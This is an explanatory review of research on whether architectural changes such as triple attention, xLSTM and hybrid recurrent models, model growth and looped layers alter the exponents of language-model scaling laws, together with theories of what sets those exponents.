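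The compute needed for ordinary attention grows with the square of the text length, n, and for triple attention with its cube. The developers, a team at Meta, therefore limited each token to a window of 512 positions for the first key and 32 for the second. That leaves 16,384 pairs per token and takes 6n × 16,384 operations per unit of width, compared with 2n² for ordinary attention. The two operation counts are equal at about 48,000 tokens, so windowed triple attention takes more compute than ordinary attention on shorter texts. The team used it in every fourth layer.

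### Three models per line

The Meta team trained mixtures of experts with 1, 2 and 3.5 billion active parameters (57, 100 and 176 billion in total), once with each kind of attention. They measured the loss on GSM8k (school mathematics), MMLU and MMLU-pro (exam questions) and MBPP (short Python programs) instead of general text. They estimated the exponent α by fitting a straight line to log loss against log active parameters. The last column gives the change in loss from switching to triple attention at each size, from smallest to largest.

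| Benchmark | α, Transformer | α, 2-simplicial | Increase in α | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 0.142 | 0.168 | 18.5% | +0.8%, −1.5%, −2.3% |
| MMLU | 0.126 | 0.136 | 8.5% | +0.2%, −1.2%, −1.1% |
| MMLU-pro | 0.090 | 0.108 | 20.2% | 0.0%, −0.7%, −2.2% |
| MBPP | 0.172 | 0.184 | 6.8% | +0.9%, −1.0%, −0.5% |

Each line has two adjustable parameters and is fitted to only three points, so a close fit is weak evidence. On MMLU and MBPP, triple attention's advantage shrank between the second and third model sizes, so the ordinary Transformer had the steeper curve over that range. Triple attention's higher α on these two benchmarks depends on the smallest model, where it did worse. A 1% error in the loss of the smallest or largest model would move α by about 0.008, and the differences on MMLU and MBPP are only 0.011 and 0.012. The evidence from GSM8k and MMLU-pro is stronger because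 the advantage grew with each increase in model size.

The fits also omit the irreducible loss. As in other fits of this kind, this omission would tend to flatten the better architecture's line, so it probably doesn't explain the result.

The comparison doesn't account for triple attention's extra compute, because the horizontal axis shows parameters. How much this matters depends on the model's width and the length of the texts. In a standard layer 4,096 units wide, computing the triple scores takes about as many operations as everything else in the layer. With texts of 8,192 tokens and one such layer in four, total compute would rise by about 18%.

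If an ordinary Transformer used that 18% for extra parameters, its fitted α implies that its loss would fall by 2.3% on GSM8k, 2.1% on MMLU, 1.5% on MMLU-pro and 2.8% on MBPP. Triple attention would then keep a clear advantage at the largest size only on MMLU-pro. However, the window is fixed, so the relative overhead shrinks as models get wider. Accounting for it would therefore mainly worsen triple attention's constant, not its slope.

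### From a parameter exponent to a compute exponent

A small percentage increase in α raises the compute exponent γ by only about half that percentage. The factor is β/(α+β), which is also the allocation exponent a. If α and β start equal and β doesn't change, the 7% to 20% increases in α in the table raise γ by 3% to 9%.

Nobody knows whether β stays the same under triple attention, because the Meta team trained all the models on the same number of tokens. The two exponents can move in opposite directions and leave γ almost unchanged, as they did in the 2024 law for mixtures of experts.

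The team cautions that the technique may be more useful when training text, rather than compute, is scarce. But a higher α is of limited help when text is scarce, because it leaves the data penalty unchanged. The team also describes its code as far from ready for production.

*Fast and Simplex* also suggests that tokens could grow more slowly than parameters, but the Chinchilla formula implies the reverse for compute-optimal training. The optimal number of tokens grows as C^(α/(α+β)), so raising α while β stays the same means data must grow faster. Getting more out of limited text would require a smaller B or a larger β, and this experiment measured neither. It found a steeper slope and a worse constant on the parameter axis, with the two curves crossing between 1 and 2 billion active parameters.

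### A memory of fixed size

Lower-compute designs do not score pairs of tokens. Modern recurrent networks carry a fixed amount of stored information from token to token, as the classic LSTM does, but their update is linear in the stored values, so the hardware can process a whole training text in parallel. State-space models, such as Mamba-2, work on the same principle.

Removing attention saves a smaller share of compute as models get wider, unless the training texts get longer as well. In training on texts of s tokens, the pairwise scores and averages add roughly s/(12d) of the layer's other compute to a Transformer layer of width d. At 8,192 tokens, that is two thirds at a width of 1,024, but only a sixth at 4,096.

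In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared the xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, with the Llama 2 design, a standard Transformer with full attention. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Because 6ND leaves out the FLOP used to compute attention scores, they used a fuller count for both architectures. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every amount of compute they tested.

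Beck and colleagues fitted total loss without a floor, at several ratios of tokens to parameters, and found nearly equal exponents for the Transformer and the xLSTM. At 22 tokens per parameter, the exponent was 0.050 for the Transformer and 0.047 for the xLSTM. At ratios from 44 to 550, the Transformer's exponent was between 0.047 and 0.049 and the xLSTM's was 0.046 or 0.047. Taken literally, the exponents at 22 tokens per parameter imply that the xLSTM's compute multiplier falls by about 13% with every tenfold increase in compute.

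Such a decline could occur because the saving on attention shrinks with width, as described above, or because the fit omits the loss floor, which flattens the line of whichever architecture has the lower loss. If the Transformer's loss were 2.5 nats and the floor 1.8, an xLSTM with the same γ and a 2.3% lower loss would show this difference in slope.

The constant also seems to improve only when loss is plotted against compute. When Beck and colleagues plotted the loss of compute-optimal models against parameter count, both architectures fell close to a single line. For a given compute budget, the best xLSTM was larger than the best Transformer but trained on a similar number of tokens. Its loss was probably lower because the compute saved on attention went into extra parameters.

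The xLSTM's advantage at equal compute grew with context length when Beck and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with contexts of 2,048 and 16,384 tokens. As the context grew, the compute-optimal Transformer became much smaller and trained on fewer tokens, while the compute-optimal xLSTM stayed about the same size and trained on slightly more. Losses at different context lengths aren't directly comparable, because longer contexts also changed which documents went into the batches.

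Several choices may have favoured the xLSTM. Its developers ran the study and derived the training recipe for both architectures from an earlier xLSTM. Their Transformer's allocation exponent was 0.575, which matches what Porian and colleagues found before tuning the optimizer for each model size. Beck and colleagues say such tuning would have taken too much compute. Their Transformer also used full attention in every layer, which takes more compute than the approach of many newer Transformers, which restrict most layers to a window of recent tokens.

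### Combining recurrence with attention

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a Transformer with a recurrent network called Gated DeltaNet and a hybrid of the two. A Gated DeltaNet layer stores information in a matrix that links keys to values. For each token, the layer shrinks the whole matrix slightly, reduces or reverses what is stored under the current key, adds the new value, and uses the query to read an output. One such layer in the paper's 7-billion-parameter model stores about 0.55 million numbers, however long the text. An ordinary attention layer of similar size stores 268 million for a 32,000-token text.

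The two mechanisms have different weaknesses. On small artificial tasks, the recurrent network could track a long series of updates but lost accuracy when it had to look up one of many stored items, and the Transformer did the opposite. When a task required both, with 128 updates and 128 items, the Transformer scored 54%, the recurrent network 64%, and the hybrid, which uses attention in every fourth layer, 100%.

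For the scaling comparison, Merrill and colleagues trained seven sizes of each architecture, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured the loss at five points in each run, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to each architecture separately. The last column combines the fitted α and β.

| Architecture | Floor | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.65 | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.115 |
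| Hybrid | 1.60 | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.111 |
| Gated DeltaNet alone | 1.46 | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0.101 |

The Transformer has the highest γ here but also the highest floor, and the fit can offset a change in one with a change in the other. The 95% interval for the Transformer's α is wide, running from 0.14 to 0.34, and includes all three estimates. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the exponents are statistically indistinguishable.

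They then set α and β to 0.22 for all three architectures and fitted only the floor and the constants A and B. The constant A barely differed, but the data constant B was 94.9 for the Transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. With β at 0.22, the hybrid therefore needs about 44% fewer tokens to reach the same data penalty.

This is good evidence for a better constant on the data axis if the exponents are equal, but the second fit assumes they are and so can't test it. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the resampling treats the 35 measurements for each architecture as independent when they come from only seven runs.

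The two fits give different trends for the compute multiplier. With free exponents, the predicted losses imply that the hybrid's multiplier stays near 1.7 from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. With fixed exponents, it falls from about 1.7 to between 1.3 and 1.4 over the same range, and the Transformer overtakes the hybrid between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The multiplier falls because the loss floor in the second fit is about 0.03 nats higher for the hybrid. Merrill and colleagues don't regard that difference as conclusive, so the crossing is not a serious forecast, but their data don't establish whether the hybrid's advantage grows, shrinks or stays the same.

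The paper's own projection is that token savings grow from 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. This is a different comparison because it holds the target loss at 2.474 nats as the model grows. The 70-billion-parameter Transformer therefore needs only 9 billion tokens, or 0.13 per parameter, and no developer would train a model that size on so little data. The 95% interval for the savings at 70 billion parameters runs from 0.71 to 5.81 times.

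A full-scale run gives firmer evidence for the size of the gain. The 7-billion-parameter hybrid matched the final web-text loss of Olmo 3, a closely matched Transformer, with 35% fewer tokens, a multiplier of about 1.5. The fitted laws predicted both models' final losses to within 0.3%. For a 32-billion-parameter Transformer, they predicted a loss of 2.05 nats, but it reached 2.02, so it scaled better than its fitted curve. That error is as large as the difference in loss between the two 7-billion-parameter models.

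Unlike the xLSTM's gain, the hybrid's does not come simply from reducing attention compute. Merrill and colleagues used 6ND to estimate compute in their compute-optimal comparison, which ignores the lower compute of the hybrid's layers. Olmo 3 also already restricted three quarters of its attention layers to a window, and the hybrid replaced exactly those layers.

### Which replacement, and how much attention to keep

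The ranking depends on the recurrent layer. When Merrill and colleagues built the hybrid with Mamba-2 instead of Gated DeltaNet, it beat the Transformer at most sizes but fell behind at 1 billion parameters, where its error on their benchmark suite was 0.698 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.682 for the Transformer and 0.669 for the Gated DeltaNet hybrid. Mamba-2 without attention did worse than the Transformer at most sizes, particularly the larger ones. These comparisons used the same optimizer settings throughout, so they have the same weakness as those of Tay and colleagues.

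The best proportion of attention layers also changed with scale. Models with attention in one layer out of eight did at least as well as those with one in four from 60 to 190 million parameters, but one in four was better from 600 million upwards. Choosing the ratio from the smallest models would therefore have left the larger ones with too few attention layers.

Average loss may also miss part of what attention contributes, because most tokens are predictable from nearby text. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) therefore fits two laws for each design, one for loss on ordinary web text and one for a measure of long-context prediction on government reports. In *Olmo Hybrid*, whether the hybrid or the Transformer did better depended on context length. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the hybrid scored 92.8 at 4,000 tokens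 and the Transformer 95.8. At 64,000 tokens, with the same method of extending the context, the hybrid scored 76.9 and the Transformer 70.9.

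## Growing a model during training, and looped layers

The designs in the previous section change what happens inside a layer. Chen and colleagues instead change how many layers each token passes through and when in training those layers are added. They claim this raises the compute exponent γ.

### Three stages and a boundary operator

All their models consist of standard Transformer layers, called blocks, arranged in three stages. The prelude turns the input into e, a list of numbers for each position. The core then updates a running state, h, in one or more passes, and the coda turns the final state into predictions. The three stages have about the same number of blocks at every model size.

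In an ordinary Transformer, each block adds its output to the running state, so the state grows as it moves through the stack. The contribution of a late block is then small in comparison and may hardly change the prediction, a problem known as the curse of depth. To counter it, Chen and colleagues apply a boundary operator before each core pass and again before the coda. It replaces h with

Norm(h) + αe

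Norm(h) rescales the state to a standard size, so the next blocks can change it more. Adding αe, the prelude's output times a fixed number α, gives later stages direct access to the input. In a model with one core pass, h starts at zero, so the first application only passes on αe. Most of the change is therefore one rescaling and one addition before the coda.

A looped Transformer runs the same core several times with one set of weights, so each extra pass adds compute but no parameters. If each pass has its own weights instead, the model is a deeper Transformer with the operator.

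Model growth changes the number of passes partway through training:

1. Training starts with two core passes, each with its own weights.
2. After about 70% of the tokens, the program copies both trained cores and stacks the copies on top of the originals, for four passes in total.
3. The copies start out identical to the originals, but further training adjusts them separately.

In the looped version of growth, the single core starts running four times instead of two. In the largest grown model of the main series, a token passes through 24 blocks before growth and 36 after it, or about 28 on average. That is 23% fewer than with 36 blocks from the start.

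### Eight designs, tuned separately

Chen and colleagues trained eight series of models on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, using up to about 10^20 FLOP per run. Comparisons between the designs isolate one change at a time. For example, adding the operator to a standard Transformer leaves its parameter count and compute almost unchanged.

They also tuned each design separately. They adjusted the hyperparameters one at a time, in two rounds, using models of about 200 million parameters. They then searched for the best number of tokens per stored parameter at five compute budgets. The best number was 5 for the standard Transformer, 6 with the operator, and 7 or 8 with growth. For the grown designs, they also searched for the best moment to grow. Finally, they fitted a rule for lowering the learning rate as models get larger.

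When the operator design used the standard Transformer's hyperparameters instead of its own, its loss rose by 0.008 nats at the tuning size, and its multiplier no longer grew with scale.

### The multipliers and the exponents

The table below gives parameter and block counts for models 2,304 units wide, and multipliers over the standard Transformer at two levels of the standard model's compute. The multipliers for the two shared-weight designs are those of their separate-weight counterparts divided by the ratios in the paper.

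| Design | Stored parameters | Blocks per token | Multiplier at 10^18 FLOP | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOP | Implied increase in γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 1.4 billion | 18 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Deeper, no operator | 1.8 billion | 24 | 1.08 | 1.08 | none |
| Operator, one core pass | 1.4 billion | 18 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 2% |
| Operator, two passes, shared weights | 1.4 billion | 24 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 3% |
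| Operator, two passes, separate weights | 1.8 billion | 24 | 1.19 | 1.34 | 3% |
| Operator and growth, shared weights | 1.4 billion | 24, then 36 | 1.12 | 1.36 | 4% |
| Operator and growth, separate weights | 2.5 billion | 24, then 36 | 1.30 | 1.55 | 4% |

The last column follows from the two multipliers. The grown design in the bottom row needs 7.7 × 10^17 FLOP to match the standard model's loss at 10^18 FLOP, and 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP to match its loss at 10^20. An 84-fold increase in compute therefore lowers the grown design's loss as much as a hundredfold increase lowers the standard model's. If both follow power laws with the same floor, 84^γ′ = 100^γ, so γ′/γ = log 100 / log 84, or about 1.04.

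Chen and colleagues fitted exponents to the whole series and got 0.1113 for the standard Transformer and 0.1168 for the grown design, an increase of 4.9%. At these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 510 times the compute for the standard design and 380 times for the grown one. On FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from the same source, the exponents are 0.1095 and 0.1146.

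Judging by Chen and colleagues' multipliers, the operator seems to raise the exponent more than growth does, although they describe growth as the largest influence. Between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, adding the operator to the deeper design changes the multiplier from a flat 1.08 to one that rises from 1.19 to 1.34, which implies a γ about 2.6% higher. Growth multiplies that by a further 1.09 at 10^18 FLOP and 1.16 at 10^20, which implies an increase in γ of about another 1.4%. Growth has a similar effect without the operator, so the two gains seem to be independent.

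### The 7.4-billion-parameter run

To test the fit, Chen and colleagues trained a grown model on FineWeb-Edu with 1.23 × 10^21 FLOP, eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The model grew from 5 billion to 7.4 billion parameters. Their fitted curves give the grown design a multiplier of 1.6 at 10^20 FLOP, 1.8 at this run's compute and 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP.

The run's loss was 0.03 nats below the forecast, so the grown design's curve did not flatten. But no standard Transformer was trained at that scale, and the multiplier of 1.8 compares two extrapolated curves. That multiplier corresponds to a loss difference of about 0.04 nats, not much more than the forecast error. A standard Transformer's loss might also have been lower than forecast, as it was for the largest one in *Olmo Hybrid*.

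The run also matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, with about a twentieth of the compute. The comparison uses CORE, a set of 22 tasks on which guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. The grown model scored 0.387 and GPT-3 an estimated 0.385. The comparison is not controlled, because the two models trained on different data and the GPT-3 score comes from a separate evaluation. By the paper's forecasts, a standard Transformer trained with the modern recipe would need 2.5 to 3.5 times the grown model's compute to reach GPT-3's scores. At least a factor of five in the compute saving must therefore come from other differences between 2020 and 2026. One of these is the training text. The grown design needs about 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same scores when it trains on FineWeb instead of FineWeb-Edu.

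### A higher exponent or a lower floor

The multiplier's growth within the measured range hardly depends on the assumed floor, because Chen and colleagues measured it by comparing the compute at which two designs reach the same loss. The exponents do depend on the floor. Chen and colleagues fitted it to the standard Transformer and used the same value for every design, so a difference in the floor could look like a difference in the exponent, as in the LSTM comparison.

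Some of the published losses fit that alternative. In the runs used to determine the number of tokens, the two-pass design with separate weights had a lower loss than the standard Transformer by 0.040, 0.037 and 0.042 nats at three compute budgets spanning a roughly sixfold range. A lower floor would produce a gap that stays the same in nats while the loss falls.

If the standard floor is about 1.8 nats, a floor 0.05 nats lower for the grown design would explain the rise from 1.30 to 1.55 without a change in the exponent. The multiplier at 10^25 FLOP would then be between 4 and 5 instead of 2.7. Either way, the advantage grows with scale, but the data aren't sufficient to determine how fast.

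### Could tuning explain it?

The exponents differ by 0.0055, and the statistical error in each is below 0.001. The result on FineWeb-Edu is similar, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But both sets of runs used the same tuning recipe, and the difference is small enough for a tuning error to matter.

At 10^20 FLOP, the grown design's loss is about 0.05 nats lower than the standard Transformer's. If the multiplier had stayed at 1.30, the difference would be about 0.03. The evidence for a higher exponent is therefore a difference of about 0.02 nats at the top of the range, or about 0.01 for the operator alone. Halving or doubling the standard Transformer's learning rate raises its loss by about 0.015 nats. Chen and colleagues fitted the learning-rate rule on models of roughly 200 to 330 million parameters and used it for standard models of up to 1.8 billion. If the rule became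 less accurate as the standard Transformer got larger, the other designs would seem to have better exponents.

One of their own tests shows this. When they kept the learning rate the same at every size, the looped and grown designs looked better than they do in the main results, because the standard Transformer needs its learning rate reduced the most as it grows. All the runs also used the same batch size of about half a million tokens, which gives the smallest standard model only about 1,100 training steps. A similar setting distorted the results for small models in Kaplan's experiments.

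The study handles tuning better than most and includes a prediction beyond the fitted range. Its main weakness is that the fit covers only a hundredfold range of compute. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment as of early October 2026.

### Usable depth as an explanation

Chen and colleagues explain both effects by computational depth, their term for the number of blocks that meaningfully change the prediction. They argue that a Transformer can waste depth in two ways. Late blocks may do little because of the curse of depth, which the operator counters. Early in training, a network is still learning simple patterns and may not need all its blocks, so growth adds blocks later.

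Neither kind of waste would affect the exponent if it took the same share of compute at every scale. But the models in these series get deeper as they get larger, so if the wasted share rises with depth, removing the waste saves a larger fraction of the compute at larger scales.

To estimate usable depth, they converted the state after each block into a prediction and recorded the block at which that prediction came close to the model's final one. At 10^20 FLOP this happened at block 20 in the deeper design without the operator, at block 24 with the operator, and at block 36 with growth. The largest models in the last two series have 24 and 36 blocks, so by this measure they use their full depth.

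Another experiment supports the depth explanation more directly. As width increased with depth fixed at 11 blocks, the operator still helped, but its multiplier no longer grew. A third result is harder to reconcile with this explanation, which predicts that deeper models should benefit more. In a series with twice as many blocks for the same width, the operator's advantage stopped growing over the measured range.

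### Looping without growth

Looping alone adds almost nothing in these experiments. Two passes with shared weights have nearly the same multipliers as one pass with the operator. Chen and colleagues tried one to six passes at a range of model sizes, and the best number stayed between one and two at every compute budget.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, found that looping makes models worse at equal compute. They trained 116 models in which every token passes through 20 layers. In the ordinary version all 20 layers are different. In the looped versions, 16 of the 20 steps consist of 8 layers run twice, 4 layers run four times or 2 layers run eight times. They fitted all four versions with

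L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ · N_rec)^α + B/D^β

where N_once counts the parameters used once, N_rec those in the loop, and r is the number of passes. If φ were 1, running a layer again would be as good as adding a new one, and if it were 0, repetition would be useless. The fit gave 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. A four-pass model with 410 million parameters therefore performs like an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

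Under this formula, looping can change only the constant. If r and the proportions of the model stay fixed, the bracket is a fixed multiple of the parameter count, and a four-pass model needs about 1.7 times the compute of an ordinary one at every scale. Schwethelm and colleagues also trained a pair of models with about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, 20 times the largest amount in the fit. The looped model's loss was 0.061 nats higher, within the range of 0.05 to 0.08 found at smaller budgets, so the gap was not shrinking.

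Their result conflicts less with that of Chen and colleagues than it seems to. In both studies, a model that shares weights needs more compute than a model of the same depth with separate weights. For two passes, Chen and colleagues put the extra compute at only 6% to 8%, partly because they loop a smaller share of the model. Even after allowing for this, their figures correspond to a φ of about 0.8.

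Some of the remaining difference may come from how the passes are connected. Schwethelm and colleagues raised φ to 0.65 with hyperconnections, which carry two parallel versions of the state from one pass to the next and mix them. Their two-pass model then matched or beat the ordinary Transformer at some budgets. However, they did not add hyperconnections to the ordinary Transformer, and the operator results suggest that it might have benefited too.

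### More loops at a fixed model size

Looping looks better when model size is fixed. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) trained looped models with 140 and 370 million parameters and divided each compute budget between loops and tokens. As compute C increased, the best number of loops grew as about C^0.40 and the best number of tokens as C^0.78. The looped models reached a lower loss than unlooped models of the same size trained with the same compute.

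A developer could also spend that compute on a larger model, an option that Prairie and colleagues did not test. Chen and colleagues found that the best number of passes rises with compute if model size is fixed, but not if the model can grow.

*Truncate or Not?* (2026), which fits a scaling law to nearly 600 runs, also finds that the best number of loops grows with compute at a fixed model size. One of its looped models has about 27% fewer parameters than the compute-optimal unlooped model and reaches a lower loss, but it took 8% more compute to train. This is useful where memory is scarce, but it is not clear evidence that looping saves compute. The best way to loop may also depend on the compute budget. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) compares seven designs and finds that repeating the middle layers works best at small budgets, while repeating the whole stack can reach a lower loss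 when compute is plentiful.

Repeated training data also favours looping. Chen and colleagues trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens, which caused larger models to memorize the text. Looping adds depth without adding parameters that could store the text. The best number of loops rose from between one and two at the smallest budget to about seven at the largest. Looped models matched the best unlooped model's loss with 2.2 times less compute, even when the unlooped model's weight decay was tuned at every size. With 250 million tokens repeated four times, however, the best number of loops stayed between one and two.

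### Looped mixtures of experts

At equal compute, a looped dense model has fewer parameters than an unlooped one. A mixture of experts can avoid this trade-off by adding experts. *SMELT* (2026), from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and other groups, uses this approach to compare looped and unlooped models with nearly the same compute per token, total parameters and memory for stored context.

One of its examples starts from a 12-layer model and runs the middle six layers twice. To offset the six extra layer passes, the researchers reduced the width from 1,280 to 1,056. This made each expert smaller, so they raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288 to restore the total parameter count.

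They trained pairs of models at four sizes, with up to 54 billion non-embedding parameters, and fitted a separate scaling law to each design. The looped design's saving in training compute grew with scale from 6.8% to 18.0%, which corresponds to a rise in the compute multiplier from 1.07 to 1.22. At 10^21 FLOP the multiplier is about 1.17. This is the strongest evidence that looping without growth can have an advantage that increases with scale, but the training text is private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly.

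Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, find that the benefit of additional loops has a limit. In their law for dense models, R passes through a looped part with N_loop parameters give an effective model size of

N + κ₁ · N_loop · (1 − e^(−(R−1)/κ₂))

where κ₁ and κ₂ are fitted constants. However many passes the model makes, it gains at most κ₁ · N_loop effective parameters. They fitted the law on models with up to eight passes, and it predicted losses at 16 passes with a typical error of 0.009, compared with 0.031 for a formula like that of Schwethelm and colleagues. If the looped part keeps the same share of the model as it grows, this law also lets looping change only the constant.

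In mixture-of-experts models, the limit rises as a smaller share of the parameters is active. A developer who makes models sparser as compute grows could therefore get an increasing benefit from looping. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi suggest that sparser models benefit more because the router can send a token to different experts on each pass. In the models from *SMELT*, though, the experts chosen on the first and second passes overlapped substantially, so switching experts may explain only part of the gain.

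## What theory says sets the exponent

Growth and looping change γ by a few per cent, if at all. Whether any architecture can change the exponent depends on what determines it, and theorists disagree about that. Some derive it from the statistics of the training data, and others from features that almost all language models share. On either view, architecture should have little effect on it. A third group argues that the exponent depends on how well a network's structure suits the task, in which case a better architecture could change it.

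### Exponents from the data

One data-based explanation is geometric. Examples described by thousands of numbers may really vary in far fewer ways, so that they lie on a smooth surface, or manifold, of some lower dimension d. Sharma and Kaplan proposed this account, and Bahri and colleagues developed related ideas. Suppose a network with N parameters can divide the surface into a number of patches proportional to N. Each patch is then about N^(−1/d) wide. If the network fits a flat approximation within each patch, its error is proportional to the square of the width, and its squared error to the fourth power:

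reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

Cross-entropy behaves the same way once the predictions are nearly right. Hoffmann and colleagues' α of 0.34 would correspond to about 12 dimensions. A better architecture might produce more patches per parameter, but that would change only the constant.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* objects that text consists of discrete tokens, which have no obvious manifold. A defender could reply that the manifold lies in the network's continuous internal representations. But different architectures might then have different manifolds, in which case the exponent would no longer depend on the data alone.

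The other data-based explanation starts from skills. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed that a smooth loss curve is the combined effect of many separate skills, a few of them needed often and most of them rarely, as Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) summarize in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*. To see how this produces a power law, rank the skills by frequency and suppose that the k-th occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−z), where z is greater than 1. A network learns them in order, and each one it hasn't learned costs the same amount of loss whenever it is needed. After n skills, the reducible loss is the total frequency of all the rest:

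(n+1)^(−z) + (n+2)^(−z) + … ∝ n^(−(z−1))

If z is 1.5, learning ten times as many skills leaves 32% of the reducible loss.

*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) works out how far down the list a network gets with a given amount of each resource.

| Resource | Number of patterns learned | Exponent of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | N^g | g(z − 1) |
| Training tokens, D | D^(1/z) | (z − 1)/z |
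| Training steps, t | t^(1/(bz)) | (z − 1)/(bz) |

The data row follows from counting how often each pattern appears in the training text. The pattern of rank k has frequency k^(−z), so it appears about D · k^(−z) times. The text therefore contains most patterns up to a rank of about D^(1/z) and few beyond it. If the network needs several examples of each pattern instead of one, the constant changes but the exponent doesn't.

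The other two rows cover the effects of architecture. The number g, which can't exceed 1, measures how efficiently a design turns parameters into learned patterns. The number b measures how strongly training favours common patterns over rare ones. Zou and colleagues find that, in a simplified deep network without nonlinear functions, b is at least 2 and can increase with depth.

They tested these formulas on artificial data with 1,000 tokens and values of z from 1.3 to 2.1. The data exponent matched the prediction in each case. With z at 1.5, the number of patterns learned grew as N^0.53, and b was 2.03. The experiment confirms the derivation on data built to fit its assumptions, but it doesn't show that real text fits them.

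Since g can't exceed 1, the data limit how much an architecture can improve α. If the amount of text determines β, the β of 0.285 from Hoffmann and colleagues implies a z of 1.40 and so an α of at most 0.40. The highest possible γ is then 0.166, only 7% above the 0.155 they found. With the β of 0.366 from Besiroglu and colleagues, the highest possible γ is 0.224, 26% above their 0.178.

These limits may be too low. In ordinary training, each step uses new text, so steps and tokens grow together. If b is 2 or more, the exponent for steps is at most half the exponent for data, so having too few steps eventually adds more to the loss than having too little data. The fitted β would then reflect the training dynamics as well as the data, and an architecture that lowered b could improve β.

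### Measuring the frequencies

Predicting an exponent requires measuring z in real text. Word frequency, the obvious candidate, doesn't work, because Enoch and Dohmatob find exponents of 0.935 and 0.944 in two text collections, and the formula (z − 1)/z gives a negative number when z is below 1. In their model, which predicts each word from the previous one through a layer of limited width, an exponent below 1 means that the error barely falls until the width grows in proportion to the vocabulary. The patterns in the theory must therefore be something other than single words, and researchers can't simply count them.

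Liu and Gore cite a more direct attempt by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, who in 2026 calculated a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 from the statistics of language. According to Liu and Gore, this range fits the early part of training, but the loss later falls more steeply than it predicts.

The order of learning also matters. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026), a single-author preprint, considers a network that skips some important patterns while learning less important ones. The number of patterns learned before the first gap then no longer determines the exponent. In one example, where that number grows as N^0.25, the loss exponent can be anything from 0.15 to 0.40. Two architectures could therefore improve at different rates even if the patterns in their data have the same frequencies.

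### Softmax and the one-third law

Liu and Gore derive the exponents from features of the network instead. Their formula has separate terms for training time t, width w and number of layers ℓ:

L = E + c₁/t^(1/3) + c₂/w + c₃/ℓ

Only the three coefficients and the floor can vary.

The time exponent comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*. The softmax function turns the output layer's scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. To make one token nearly certain, the network has to push the scores far apart. If s is their typical spread, the argument runs as follows:

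1. Once s is large, a prediction stays uncertain only where the best two tokens are nearly tied. The share of such cases shrinks as 1/s, and so does the reducible loss.
2. The slope of 1/s is −1/s², so the training signal for widening the spread fades quickly.
3. The spread therefore grows at a rate proportional to 1/s², which makes it grow as t^(1/3).
4. The loss, which is proportional to 1/s, falls as t^(−1/3).

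The law holds only in the middle of training. Early on, the predictions are still flat, and near the end the spread approaches its target value and the loss falls faster.

Liu and colleagues tested the argument on a one-layer network that learned to imitate another with 128 possible outputs. The loss fell roughly exponentially when the target probabilities were nearly equal, and followed a power law when a single output dominated. In a numerical check, the loss fell as s^(−1.15) and the training signal as s^(−2.26), instead of s^(−1) and s^(−2). These deviations nearly cancel and imply a time exponent of 0.35.

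When a model uses each token once, with a constant learning rate and batch size, training time is proportional to D, so the data exponent β is also 1/3. Liu and Gore conclude that models are limited more by the number of training steps than by the amount of new text, and that reusing text could also lower the loss if the collection is large and varied enough. Their account differs from the coverage account, in which a second pass over the same text can't teach a pattern the text doesn't contain.

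### Width, depth and the one-sixth law

The width term comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature is a direction in a space of w dimensions. Only w directions can be perpendicular to one another, so some features must overlap and interfere. The squared overlap between two random directions averages about 1/w, and the resulting loss also falls as 1/w.

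The depth term comes from averaging. Liu and Gore cite evidence that most layers of a language model make similar, small corrections to the running state. If the layers' errors are independent of one another, the squared error falls as 1/ℓ when ℓ layers are combined, just as it does when repeated measurements are averaged.

A Transformer of width w and depth ℓ has about 12w²ℓ parameters. For a fixed number of parameters N, the loss is lowest when width and depth stay in a constant ratio, so both grow as N^(1/3). The width and depth penalties therefore fall as N^(−1/3), so α is 1/3. Since β is also 1/3, γ is 1/6, and halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute. At the optimum, half of the reducible loss comes from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth.

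The coefficients also determine the best ratio of width to number of layers. For Hoffmann's models, the fit gives a ratio of about 64. Ratios from 20 to 180 raise the loss by less than 5% of its reducible part, which agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that a model's shape has little effect.

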